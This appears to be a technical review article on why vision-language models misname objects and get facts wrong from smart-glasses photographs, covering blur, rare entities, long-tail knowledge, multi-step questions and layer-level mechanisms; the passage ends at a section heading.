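One of the blurred photographs shows a can of light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly. Gemini identified it as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and described the lettering and a picture of strawberries. Llama answered tomato soup, and Molmo answered turkey chili. Another photograph shows a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" outside the frame. GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper, and the other three models answered Pepsi.

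Pepsi is a reasonable guess for a blue box with "zero" on it, but the models stated it as fact. Garg and colleagues had prompted the models to avoid vague language, so the study doesn't show whether they would have expressed uncertainty without that instruction.

The same tendency appears when models read text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes tests of DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read documents, on words with scrambled letters. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". Missing detail did not cause these errors, since the researchers had altered the spelling. The model's bias toward ordinary words outweighed the letters in the picture. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports a similar result for text in everyday scenes, where models read real words accurately but failed when those words were replaced with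 meaningless ones.

Guessing a name from partial text often helps. GPT-4.1 correctly named a bag of Tide Pods from a photograph that showed only part of the name. Guessing is riskier with an unfamiliar brand or surname, which the model may treat as a misspelling of something more common.

### Why the model doesn't ask for a better photograph

A model processes a blurred photograph in the same way as a sharp one, and if its input size is fixed, the encoder produces the same number of visual tokens for both. Blur weakens the evidence for the right name, but some name is usually still the most probable answer, and the model writes it in its normal confident style. It would ask for another photograph only if that request were more probable than any of the names.

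Training gives models little reason to ask for a better view. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, point out that developers who train models to read text generally assume clean images and have few labelled examples of damaged ones. Tests can also discourage these requests. A model that told a wearer "I can't read that, please move closer" would probably get no credit in WearVQA, even if the label was unreadable.

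Models can often detect that something is hidden and still answer as if it weren't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, built 240 computer-generated rooms and gradually hid an object behind another one. The eight models were good at detecting whether the object was visible. The researchers also asked about its position or size when less than 5% of it was showing, and the correct choice was "cannot determine". GPT-5.4 chose it 21.1% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 51.4% of the time.

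GPT-4o was the most cautious of the eight models, at 63.6%, but had the lowest accuracy on questions that did have an answer. A prompt that told GPT-5 Mini to check visibility first raised its correct abstentions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. So the prompt mostly made the model answer less often, whether or not the question had an answer. These were mainly multiple-choice questions about furniture, and models might behave differently when a wearer asks about a real product.

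*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) directly tested whether models ask for help. Each question came with an unclear picture and a list of options: four possible names, "I do not know", and requests such as moving whatever blocked the view. A model that chose a request received a new picture and could try again. GPT-5.2 made an average of 0.2 requests per question, so it asked for help on at most about one question in five. When toy blocks hid the object, it made almost no requests and never reached the right answer. When the photographs were artificially degraded and it could ask for better quality, it averaged 0.3 requests.

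The accuracies are low by design, because the researchers removed pictures that models could often identify at first sight. It is harder to explain why the models rarely asked, since asking was a listed option and usually the best one. Hints that encouraged asking led to more requests but improved accuracy only slightly. Training with rewards worked better, including on types of picture not covered in the training.

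He et al. used rewards to train a small model to copy clear characters, copy and flag damaged ones that a person could still make out, and leave a gap for anything unreadable. In the word "Beautiful" with the "t" and the "i" covered, the correct output is "Beau", a gap and "ful". On 400 test images of damaged documents, the trained model scored 58.1 out of 100 for matching the correct text, against 30.2 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ordinary reading ability stayed about the same. The comparison probably overstates the trained model's advantage, because GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the clear characters, which suggests that the unusual answer format lowered its score a lot.

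A system can detect a bad picture without relying on the VLM. The GLIMPSE glasses estimate blur from their motion sensors and the camera's exposure time, and discard blurred frames before trying to read them. The system can also warn the model in its prompt that the scene is blurred, cropped or badly lit. Ramachandran and colleagues do not report how much these warnings change the answers.

Be My AI, an app that describes pictures for blind people, already sometimes suggests taking another photograph. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people by Garg and colleagues, 47 commented on this kind of feedback, and 26 found it useful. Others complained that the app didn't explain how to fix the problem. One said it was hard to know whether the lighting, placement or angle was at fault.

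### Questions about things that aren't there

Models can also pick up false information from the question. In *EGOILLUSION*, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) wrote 8,000 questions about more than 1,400 first-person videos. Many of the questions are deliberately misleading. For example, they might change "Where did the person leave their keys?" to "Why did the person leave their hat?", although the video contains no hat. In other questions, they swapped the object in the person's hand for another object in the room, or changed the order of events.

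Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 59.4%, and GPT-4o got 58.8%. Human volunteers scored 86.1%. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. When Gemini and a smaller model, MiniCPM, got these questions wrong, their answers were much more often "yes" than "no".

In this test, the models often failed to check whether the thing in the question existed. That could matter to someone who asks their smart glasses about a hat they never put down. But a wearer who asks "who wrote this book?" is normally looking at a book, so Gemini's 40.6% error rate is not an estimate of how often it would be wrong in ordinary use. The test also can't show that the first-person view causes the errors, because Seth and colleagues did not try the same tricks on ordinary videos. Training on first-person video didn't clearly help. VideoLLaMA3 scored 58.3%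 with such training, and MiniCPM scored 58.9% without it.

### The same object, photographed both ways

The cleanest test would be to photograph the same objects with camera glasses and with a carefully held camera, then ask the same factual questions about both pictures. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding* (2025) comes close because it pairs first-person and outside views of the same scenes, but its questions require the model to combine the two pictures.

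Without that test, it is hard to separate the harm done by the viewpoint itself from the harm done by blur, small size and the other faults. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, concludes that general models do much worse on first-person video. But its main evidence concerns actions. One model, LaViLa, got 74.3% on nouns but only 46.6% on verbs. The viewpoint may therefore do less harm when a wearer asks what something is than when they ask what they are doing with it.

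Some evidence comes from changing the view of a single object or pair of objects. Zhang and colleagues used real photographs of 35 pairs of objects from different viewpoints and asked which object was larger. GPT-5 Mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of the pairs, each time choosing the object that looked bigger in the picture. One product photograph in Garg and colleagues' study shows a blurred, sideways box of the cold medicine Mucinex with half of the "M" outside the frame. All four models failed to name the product. Three of the four named it correctly from a second photograph, which was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M".

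## Why do rare things get wrong names and wrong facts?

A sharp photograph helps little if the model never learned what the thing in it looks like. Suppose a wearer in Taiwan takes a clear picture of a Temple tree frog, a local species, and asks what the frog eats. To answer from parametric knowledge, the model must have trained on enough pictures paired with the frog's name to recognize it, and on enough text about the frog to have learned its diet.

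A rare thing can lack photographs or written information without lacking both. A supermarket's own-brand biscuits may appear in thousands of photographs while almost nobody writes about them, and a deep-sea snail may have a detailed scientific description but only a handful of photographs. Which shortage caused an error matters because a text search can supply a missing fact, but only if it starts from the right name.

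### Why the commoner name wins

A model that can't tell two similar things apart still has to choose between their names, and training pushes it towards the one that came up more often. A simplified version of the choice is

P(name | picture) ∝ P(picture | name) × P(name)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how well the picture fits the name, and the second is how often the name appeared in training. Say a common frog appeared 50 times as often as the Temple tree frog. If the wearer's photograph fits the rare frog 10 times better, the common frog still wins by five to one. If a sharper photograph fits the rare frog 200 times better, the rare frog wins by four to one. Rare things therefore need better photographs than common ones. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict the names that go with pictures rewards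 it for behaving much as if it did.

Favouring the common name works well when the wearer's surroundings resemble the training data, but poorly in a Taiwanese forest, where the nearest frog may be a species that is rare in that data.

When a model misidentifies something, it then gets the facts about it wrong too. In an example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), a model was shown a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang. It mistook the palace for the much more famous Forbidden City and placed it in Beijing.

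A model that correctly names a rare thing may still get facts about it wrong. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on text questions, cites earlier research showing that language models tend to mix up facts about rare things with facts about more popular ones.

Models don't always mistake a rare thing for a more common one. Min and colleagues describe a picture of the Dead Sea that a small model identified as the Sea of Galilee, which is hardly better known. The model relied on the lake's shape and mistook the evaporation ponds at its southern end for a channel system. It is unclear how often the wrong name is also the more common one, because none of these papers gives a count.

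### Facts that few documents mention

The evidence about text is older and more direct. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 matched documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

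Rare questions might be harder, so the researchers checked this in two ways. First, they gave people the relevant text and found that they were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Second, they deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions from a training set (about 30% of it) and trained a smaller model with and without them. Without those documents, accuracy dropped significantly on the questions that had originally had many. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents causes the difference in accuracy.

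Collecting more web pages may not help much, because things that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Across five large text collections, the document counts for the same questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Other researchers built tests around popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range widely in popularity, because popular subjects dominated existing question sets. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), Sun, Xu and colleagues wrote 18,000 questions in three popularity bands and tested 16 models. The models had particular trouble with the less popular entities. Researchers usually took such results to mean that the models had not stored the rare facts.

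Failure to store facts is no longer the main problem for the largest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them reversed so that the original subject became the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

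The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percentages, for facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages.

| | Most visited fifth | Least visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Stored facts recalled after written reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

When a leading model gets a fact about a rare thing wrong, it may well have stored the right fact and failed to produce it. Writing out its reasoning before answering helps the model recover many of these facts, and helps most with the rare ones.

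Smaller models still lack many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Most groceries and village histories don't have a Wikipedia page, and the largest models may have stored much less about them than about the subjects of even the least visited pages.

### Things that few pictures show

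SnapNTell was an early attempt to measure how an entity's popularity affects a model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Qiu and colleagues sorted entities into three bands by Wikipedia page views and tested a model built on Meta's Llama 2. Without search, it answered 24.4% of questions correctly in the top band, 19.1% in the middle and 6.8% at the bottom. They counted every other answer, including partly correct ones, as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate in the bottom band was 93.2%. Search nearly doubled accuracy in that band, but only to 12.6%.

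These scores don't show whether the model lacked the name or the fact. They also leave out the most obscure things. The researchers dropped about half of their original 14,910 entities because they had no Wikipedia page or too few pictures on Google.

WorldVQA tests only naming. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difficulty of its hardest questions to rarity, and human reviewers checked each of these questions to rule out unclear pictures and labelling errors. The researchers also removed pictures that closely matched ones in large public training collections, so that a model couldn't succeed just by memorising a particular photograph.

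The scores by category fit this explanation less well. Zhou and colleagues single out nature and culture as weak areas, and suggest that models do better on sports and brands because the web has so much about them. But the web also has a lot about entertainment, which covers films, games and other media, and 13 of the 16 models scored lower on it than on nature. The number of similar things a model has to tell apart may matter as well as the number of pictures of each.

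Few models respond to an unfamiliar thing by abstaining. The largest version of Qwen3-VL answered every WorldVQA question and got 76.5% of them wrong.

Some wrong names come from poor use of what the model has already learned. Min and colleagues chose pictures that a model identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, which meant that it had the necessary knowledge. In a failed attempt, they inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning just before the first wrong name. When the sentence gave a distinctive detail, such as the keys in the painting of Saint Peter, the model reached the right name 13.3 percentage points more often than when they inserted nothing. A general description of the picture added only 2.1 points.

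A stronger model that had the correct answer supplied the distinctive details, so the experiment measures how much a good clue helps, not how often a model would find one unaided. When the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to look for such clues, its accuracy on WorldVQA rose only from 20.5% to 22.3%. They had found a usable clue in 30.4% of pictures. Better attention to detail can therefore correct some wrong names, but most failures on WorldVQA probably come from names the model never learned well.

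Something common in the world can also be rare in training data. *CultureVLM*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues summarised by Vo and colleagues, found that 16 VLMs classified and described Western concepts well but did poorly on Asian and African ones. Nayak and colleagues and Romero and colleagues reported similar results in 2024. A street dish that millions of people eat every week can be as rare in training data as an obscure moth if few web pages both show and name it. Tests that define rarity by Wikipedia page views may miss this problem, because a page can have many readers even when the training data contains few labelled pictures of its subject.

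### A test for each kind of failure

Vo and colleagues tried to find out which shortage causes more of the errors. They put each question through a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next step.

1. The researchers ask whether the thing in the picture is, for example, a pale tussock moth. They then ask the same question with three wrong names of the same broad kind. To pass, the model must say yes to the right name and no to all three wrong ones. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
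2. If the model passes, they ask the original question, such as where the insect is native to. A correct answer gets the label "success".
3. If the answer is wrong, they repeat the question with the right name in it, and the picture still in view. If the model now answers correctly, the label is "unrecallable fact". If it is wrong again, the label is "unknown fact".

A fifth label, "visual-evidence failure", covers failures caused by poor image quality. To create examples, the researchers took pictures that a model had recognised and gradually degraded them with blur, noise, compression and shrinking until the model no longer recognised the subject. They set the size of this group to match the "unknown entity" group, so it can't be used to estimate how often poor image quality causes failures with real photographs, and the results below exclude it.

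The questions came from two existing sets, one on plant and animal species and the other, PopVQA, on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The researchers removed yes-or-no questions and any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white picture. That left 2,116 species questions and 4,863 from PopVQA. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which are all open models and probably much smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

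The table gives the range across the four models, as percentages of all questions.

| Label | Species | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20.8 at most | 34.9 at most |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

Missing facts were the most common failure in both sets, and accounted for more than half of all the species questions. The choice of questions explains much of this. One asks for the height range of a sweet cherry tree (the expected answer is 15–32 metres), and another asks what a horse lubber grasshopper uses against predators besides chemicals. Many people could name the tree or the grasshopper without knowing the answer. A small language model graded the answers, and may have added to the total by rejecting some that were roughly right.

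A model can easily pass the recognition test with only a rough idea of what the thing is. For an insect, the test drew the wrong names at random from the other insects. A model that could only identify the picture as some kind of moth would answer yes to "pale tussock moth" and no to a beetle, an ant and a dragonfly, and would pass. Even if a quarter of the available wrong names were moths, such a model would pass about 42% of the time (0.75³). Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test when its recognition is too coarse to support an answer. One of their examples may be such a case. A model answered yes to "pale tussock moth", a species that lives in Europe and Asia, but had placed the insect on the East Coast of North America.

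This weakness affects the main finding less than it might seem to. In every case labelled "unknown fact", the model still answered wrongly after the researchers supplied the right name, so better recognition alone would not have corrected these errors. A stricter test would probably move many of these cases to "unknown entity", but the model would still lack the fact. The tree gives each error only one label, so it can't show how often a model lacks both the name and the fact, though this is probably common for rare things.

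The weakness matters more for the "unrecallable fact" label, which covers questions the model answered correctly once it had the name. In some of these, the model may have recognised the thing but failed to recall the fact. In others, it may never have worked out the name from the picture.

### Repairing the answers with GPT-5

Vo and colleagues then tested whether a system could use these labels to correct its answers. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict the label before the model answered. If the probes predicted success, the system kept the first answer. Otherwise, GPT-5 carried out the repair that matched the predicted label, and the original model tried again.

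| Predicted problem | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | Produced a clearer version of the picture |
| Unknown entity | Identified the thing from the picture and described it briefly |
| Unrecallable fact | Put the tested model's own name for the thing into the question |
| Unknown fact | Supplied one to three relevant facts, based on the question and the tested model's name for the thing, without the picture |

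Accuracy rose by between 30.8 and 39.3 percentage points. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the repairs.

| Model | Species, before | Species, after | PopVQA, before | PopVQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.8 | 39.6 | 31.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6.3 | 45.6 | 30.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.1 | 45.5 | 21.9 | 55.1 |

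Some of the starting scores in the repair experiment are well below the success rates in the first experiment. Llama, for example, started at 12.1% on the species questions, compared with 20.8% in the first experiment. The repair experiment included the deliberately damaged pictures, but there were too few of them to explain the whole difference.

Much of the improvement must come from GPT-5's own knowledge, though Vo and colleagues present it as evidence that matching the repair to the cause of an error is useful. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from supplying missing facts. For this repair, GPT-5 was given the question and provided facts chosen to answer it. If it wrote that sweet cherry trees grow to between 15 and 32 metres, the smaller model only had to copy the figure.

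The researchers didn't compare these results with a run in which GPT-5 offered a name and some facts for every question, so the value of the sorting itself is unknown. The probes could also barely separate unknown facts from unrecallable ones, which made the choice between supplying facts and rewriting the question close to random. The probes averaged 53.5 on this distinction, where random guessing would get 49.8 and a perfect classifier 100.

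The experiment gives some indirect evidence about recognition. GPT-5 supplied facts without seeing the picture, so it relied on the name the tested model had produced. If those names had usually been wrong, GPT-5 would have supplied facts about the wrong things, and the gains would probably have been much smaller. But more than half of the species answers were still wrong after the repairs, perhaps partly because some names were wrong or too vague.

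### Why other studies blame recognition

CRAG-MM seems to support the opposite view. Wang and colleagues emphasise recognition because systems did much worse when there was no printed name or label to read. Min and colleagues also conclude that recognition is the main obstacle. One way to compare the studies is to count how many wrong answers a model corrects when it is given the right name.

| Questions | Models | Wrong answers that the name corrected |
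|---|---|---|
| Species (Vo and colleagues) | Four small models | About 17–30% |
| PopVQA (Vo and colleagues) | The same four | About 28–36% |
| ViQuAE (Min and colleagues) | Four small and mid-sized models that reason in writing | About 65% |
| CRAG-MM, first-person photographs (Oh and colleagues) | GPT-5 | About 20% |

These estimates are rough and don't all cover the same errors. The estimates for Vo and colleagues are calculated from the published ranges and include only things that passed the recognition test. The estimate for CRAG-MM is a net change in accuracy, and GPT-5 did not have the photograph when it was given the name.

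By this measure, the CRAG-MM questions look more like the species questions than like ViQuAE, whose answers seem to be facts that models have mostly stored. Written reasoning may widen the gap. In work by Calderon and colleagues, it helped text models recall stored facts. All the models that Min and colleagues tested used it, while the four that Vo and colleagues chose don't reason at length before they answer.

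The way each study tests recognition also affects the result. GPT-5 failed to name the subject in about 40% of the CRAG-MM examples, while the much smaller models in the species test failed to recognise it in at most 26.4%. The smaller models probably failed less often because their test was easier. They had clear, curated pictures and only had to accept or reject a name, whereas GPT-5 had to produce the name from photographs taken with smart glasses.

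Access to search probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. Vo and colleagues tested models that had to answer from parametric knowledge, so every fact missing from the weights led to a wrong answer or a lucky guess. The commercial systems in CRAG-MM could look facts up, but only under the name they had given the entity. Recognition therefore limits a system with search more than it limits a small model without it, even if both misidentify the same things.

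## Why do questions with several steps fail even when the model knows each step?

To answer "Where was this actor born?", a model has to identify the actor and then recall the birthplace. Researchers call each step a hop. "Which football club plays in the town where this actor was born?" adds a third hop. CRAG-MM uses the label "multi-hop" only for longer questions like that one, although its simple-knowledge questions, such as the one about the sofa's price, already have two hops.

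### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a system picks out the right person in a photograph 90% of the time, names that person correctly 70% of the time and recalls the right birthplace 80% of the time. The share of right answers is then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

If the system also has to find the football club, and does so 80% of the time, the share of correct answers falls to about 40%. Most answers are then wrong, even though each step fails at most 30% of the time.

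The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but they rarely do. Famous people are both easier to recognise and better documented, so models tend to succeed at both steps on the same questions. In *GraphSeer*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B questions such as which team a pictured footballer plays for. On one set of 500 questions, the model could name 35% of the subjects, and it answered 8% of the questions correctly when they included the name. (The scores are low partly because the test accepted only some of the true answers.) If the steps were independent, the model would get about 3% correct from the photograph alone, but it got 6%. On another set, it would get about 7%, but it got 11%.

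A model can also reach the right answer without completing every step. In the tests by Min and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B named the subject of 41.6% of the ViQuAE pictures but correctly answered 55.9% of the factual questions about the same pictures. A model that can't name a castle may still recognize that it is in France, and the wording of a question can further narrow the possible answers.

Both effects make chained questions easier than the multiplication suggests, but another effect makes them harder. The 80% figure for recalling a birthplace might come from a test in which the model reads the actor's name. If the model has to identify the actor from a picture, it may recall the birthplace much less often, even when it has recognised the actor.

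### The same question with a name and with a picture

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built to measure this loss. It has 15,395 pictures of popular subjects, about 64% of them celebrities, with at least two questions per subject generated from Wikidata.

The researchers first asked each model to name the subjects and kept only those it named correctly. They then asked every question in two forms, one with the name, as in "Who is Robin Williams's spouse?", and one with "the subject of this image" in its place. Because the model had already named the person correctly, a failure to recognize them could not explain a difference between the two scores.

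| Model | Subjects named correctly | Correct from the name (%) | Correct from the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 65.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

The largest gap was about 18 points, for LLaVA-1.5, which lost roughly four in ten of the answers it could give from a name. Qwen2-VL lost about one in eleven. When the researchers asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. Cohen and colleagues take this as a hint that the model identified the person too late to do more than repeat the name.

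Pictures occasionally helped. For example, a photograph of someone in a French national team shirt suggests which language they speak, while their name may not. LLaVA-1.5 could name only 6% of the subjects, so it failed to recognise the subject far more often than it failed to use what it had recognised.

The gap also appears with very simple subjects. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4V, on pictures of foods, landmarks, everyday objects and handwritten digits. They kept only questions where the model could identify the picture and answer when given both the picture and the name. On these questions, the models averaged 84.7% from the name alone and 42.1% from the picture alone. Models that could read a handwritten 5 and work out 5 + 17 often failed when the question asked for "the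 digit in the image + 17". They scored 98.7% on written sums and 31.3% on sums with the digit in a picture.

These figures probably overstate the gap, because they cover only questions the model had already answered correctly with the name in view, which raises the score for names. Cohen and colleagues did not filter their questions this way.

### Finding the layer where the identity moves

A language model processes its tokens through successive layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and each layer updates the vector at every token's position. Cohen and colleagues wanted to find the layer at which information about the subject's identity moves from the image's token positions to those of the question.

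They ran the model on two pictures, for example one of the basketball player LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and asked for a name each time. Partway through the LeBron James run, they replaced the vectors at the picture's positions with those from the same layer of the Spotify run, then let the model finish. If the model answered "Spotify", the later layers were still taking the identity from the picture's positions. If it answered "LeBron James", the information about identity had already moved to other positions, so the swap came too late to change the answer.

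In LLaVA-1.5, a swap at any layer up to the 14th changed the answer every time. Swaps stopped changing most answers at about layer 20, and at about layers 17 and 24 in the two versions of LLaVA-MORE. All three models therefore passed on the identity in the second half of their layers, which left about 8 to 15 layers to recall a fact and output it.

This leaves open whether the identity formed late, or formed early but was not used until later. In a further experiment, the researchers froze the vectors at the picture's positions, so that the layers up to the 20th could read them but not change them. LLaVA-1.5 needed many layers of processing before it could name most subjects. But the LLaVA-MORE version with the SigLIP encoder could name almost half of its subjects even with the vectors frozen from the start.

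In both LLaVA-MORE versions, the gap was larger for subjects that the model identified early than for those it identified late, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of remaining layers caused it. The gap was 18.2 points for early subjects and 15.4 for late ones in one version, and 18.3 and 17.0 in the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity stays at the image's token positions and does not reach the question's words until the middle layers. If so, the shortage of layers could still be part of the explanation, but recognising subjects sooner would not be enough to close the gap.

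### Too late for the layers that look up facts

*Too Late to Recall* describes a more specific mechanism. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which copies information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text models found that the feed-forward networks in the early layers play a large part in connecting a name to the facts about it.

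Take the question "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?"

1. The name enters the first layer as ordinary text.
2. Feed-forward networks in the early layers add related facts to the vectors at the name's positions, including the link to Argentina.
3. Attention in later layers copies the fact that the question asks for to the final position, where the model writes "Argentina".

When the model is given a photograph of the glacier, the visual tokens enter the first layer as vectors that barely resemble those of any word. The early feed-forward networks therefore receive nothing resembling the glacier's name, and add few useful facts. The model identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, after the networks that would have supplied "Argentina", and the computation cannot go back to them. The model can still name the glacier if asked, because that requires only its identity.

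The researchers measured how common the problem was by testing 14 VLMs, each on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pictures that it had identified correctly. They compared each VLM's score with that of the text-only language model inside it, which received the name instead of the picture. Models such as GPT-4o that learned from images and text together have no separate text-only version, so they appear to have been compared with themselves when given the name. Eleven of the 14 VLMs scored lower with the picture than with the name. The table shows a selection of the results.

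| Model | Correct from the name (%) | Correct from the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 |
| Pixtral Large | 68 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 |

The LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini and the smaller Qwen model lost only two to four points, which could be partly chance on 1,000 questions.

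The researchers then measured which parts of the network mattered most for correct answers in three LLaVA models with large gaps and two models with little or no gap, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In the text-only models, the early layers at the name's positions and the later layers at the final position mattered most. The LLaVA models used only the later layers, while Gemma and Qwen used both, as they did with text.

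Probes gave similar evidence. The researchers trained one at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of thing the picture showed, using the vectors at the question's words. In the LLaVA models, the probes did badly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer. The 50 kinds were general categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The test didn't cover particular glaciers or actors, which may take longer to identify.

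The most direct evidence comes from copying the missing information into the VLM. For each LLaVA model, the researchers chose 100 questions that it got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They copied the outputs of the text-only model's early feed-forward networks at the name's positions into the early layers of the VLM. On average, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Copying the same outputs to random positions recovered 16%. A third method, which fed the picture's own vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, recovered 13%.

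The result supports the idea that the early layers' contribution was missing, but the comparison with the random version makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers put the material where they calculated it would push the VLM furthest towards the text-only model's answer, but they did not do this for the random version.

The 13% is harder to reconcile with the theory. Feeding the vectors back sends the picture through the layers that look up facts again, so it should have helped a lot if lateness were the only problem. It did no better than the random placement, possibly because vectors from the middle of the network are in a form that the early layers can't use. Even with the best method, nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy remained unexplained.

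Questions with several steps can cause a similar problem after the model has recognised the picture. To answer "Who is the mother of the inventor of the transistor?", a text-only model has to identify the inventor internally before it can recall the mother. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which models answered both halves of such questions correctly but failed on the combination. Sometimes the model did identify the intermediate name internally, but its later layers didn't use it. When a wearer asks for the latest book by "this book's author", the model has to work out two unstated names, the book's and the author's.

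### Which models have the problem

The evidence that models identify a pictured entity too late to recall facts about it comes mainly from LLaVA-type models, which attach a vision encoder to a finished language model and train the combination fairly briefly. Gemma 3 learned from images and text together, and in *Too Late to Recall* it showed no gap between answering from pictures and answering from names. Qwen2.5-VL uses the same basic design as LLaVA but had far more training on images, and its largest version did slightly better from pictures than from names. So the design doesn't seem to cause the loss in accuracy, and enough training can remove most of it.

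Vo and colleagues offered the name only after a wrong answer, so their category of "unrecallable facts" counts every answer that the name corrected and none that it would have made wrong. The share of such facts can therefore be sizeable even in a model like Gemma 3 12B that does equally well overall from names and pictures, though it might suggest a larger effect in newer models.

Another kind of test suggests that such models still handle pictures and names differently. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a sentence containing a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. They then showed either the tower's name or its photograph and asked where it was. They used only subjects the model could identify and facts it could otherwise recall.

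The models usually followed the supplied sentence when the question named the subject, but they answered from memory much more often when it showed a picture. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory for some of the largest differences between the two, and for one model that showed little difference on any kind of question.

| Model and question | With the name | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
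| Gemma 3 12B, a building's country | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a painting's or sculpture's artist | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, a painting's or sculpture's artist | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a building's country | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Answering from memory gave the right answer here because the supplied sentences were false. In ordinary use, the supplied text would more often be a search result newer than the model's memory, and ignoring it would produce outdated answers.

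Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to how late the models identify what is in a picture. They argue that the early layers can match a name to the supplied sentence and hold back the remembered fact, but that with a picture the match comes too late. When they fed the picture's vectors from later layers back into the first layer, a method that had barely worked in *Too Late to Recall*, the models relied on memory about as little as they did with names.

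The two explanations are not easy to reconcile. In the LLaVA models, identifying the entity late supposedly prevents the early layers from retrieving the fact, while in these newer models the early layers retrieve it and then fail to set it aside. Both could be true if better training lets a model retrieve facts about a pictured entity early, before it has matched the picture to a name in the supplied text, but neither study tests this.

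There is little evidence about the newest models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored only two or three points lower when given a photograph instead of a name. Those gaps include photographs that the model couldn't identify, so any loss from identifying the subject late is probably smaller. Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer study of the leading commercial models. Outside researchers can't see those models' internal states, though anyone could compare their answers when given names and when given pictures.

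### Writing the name down first

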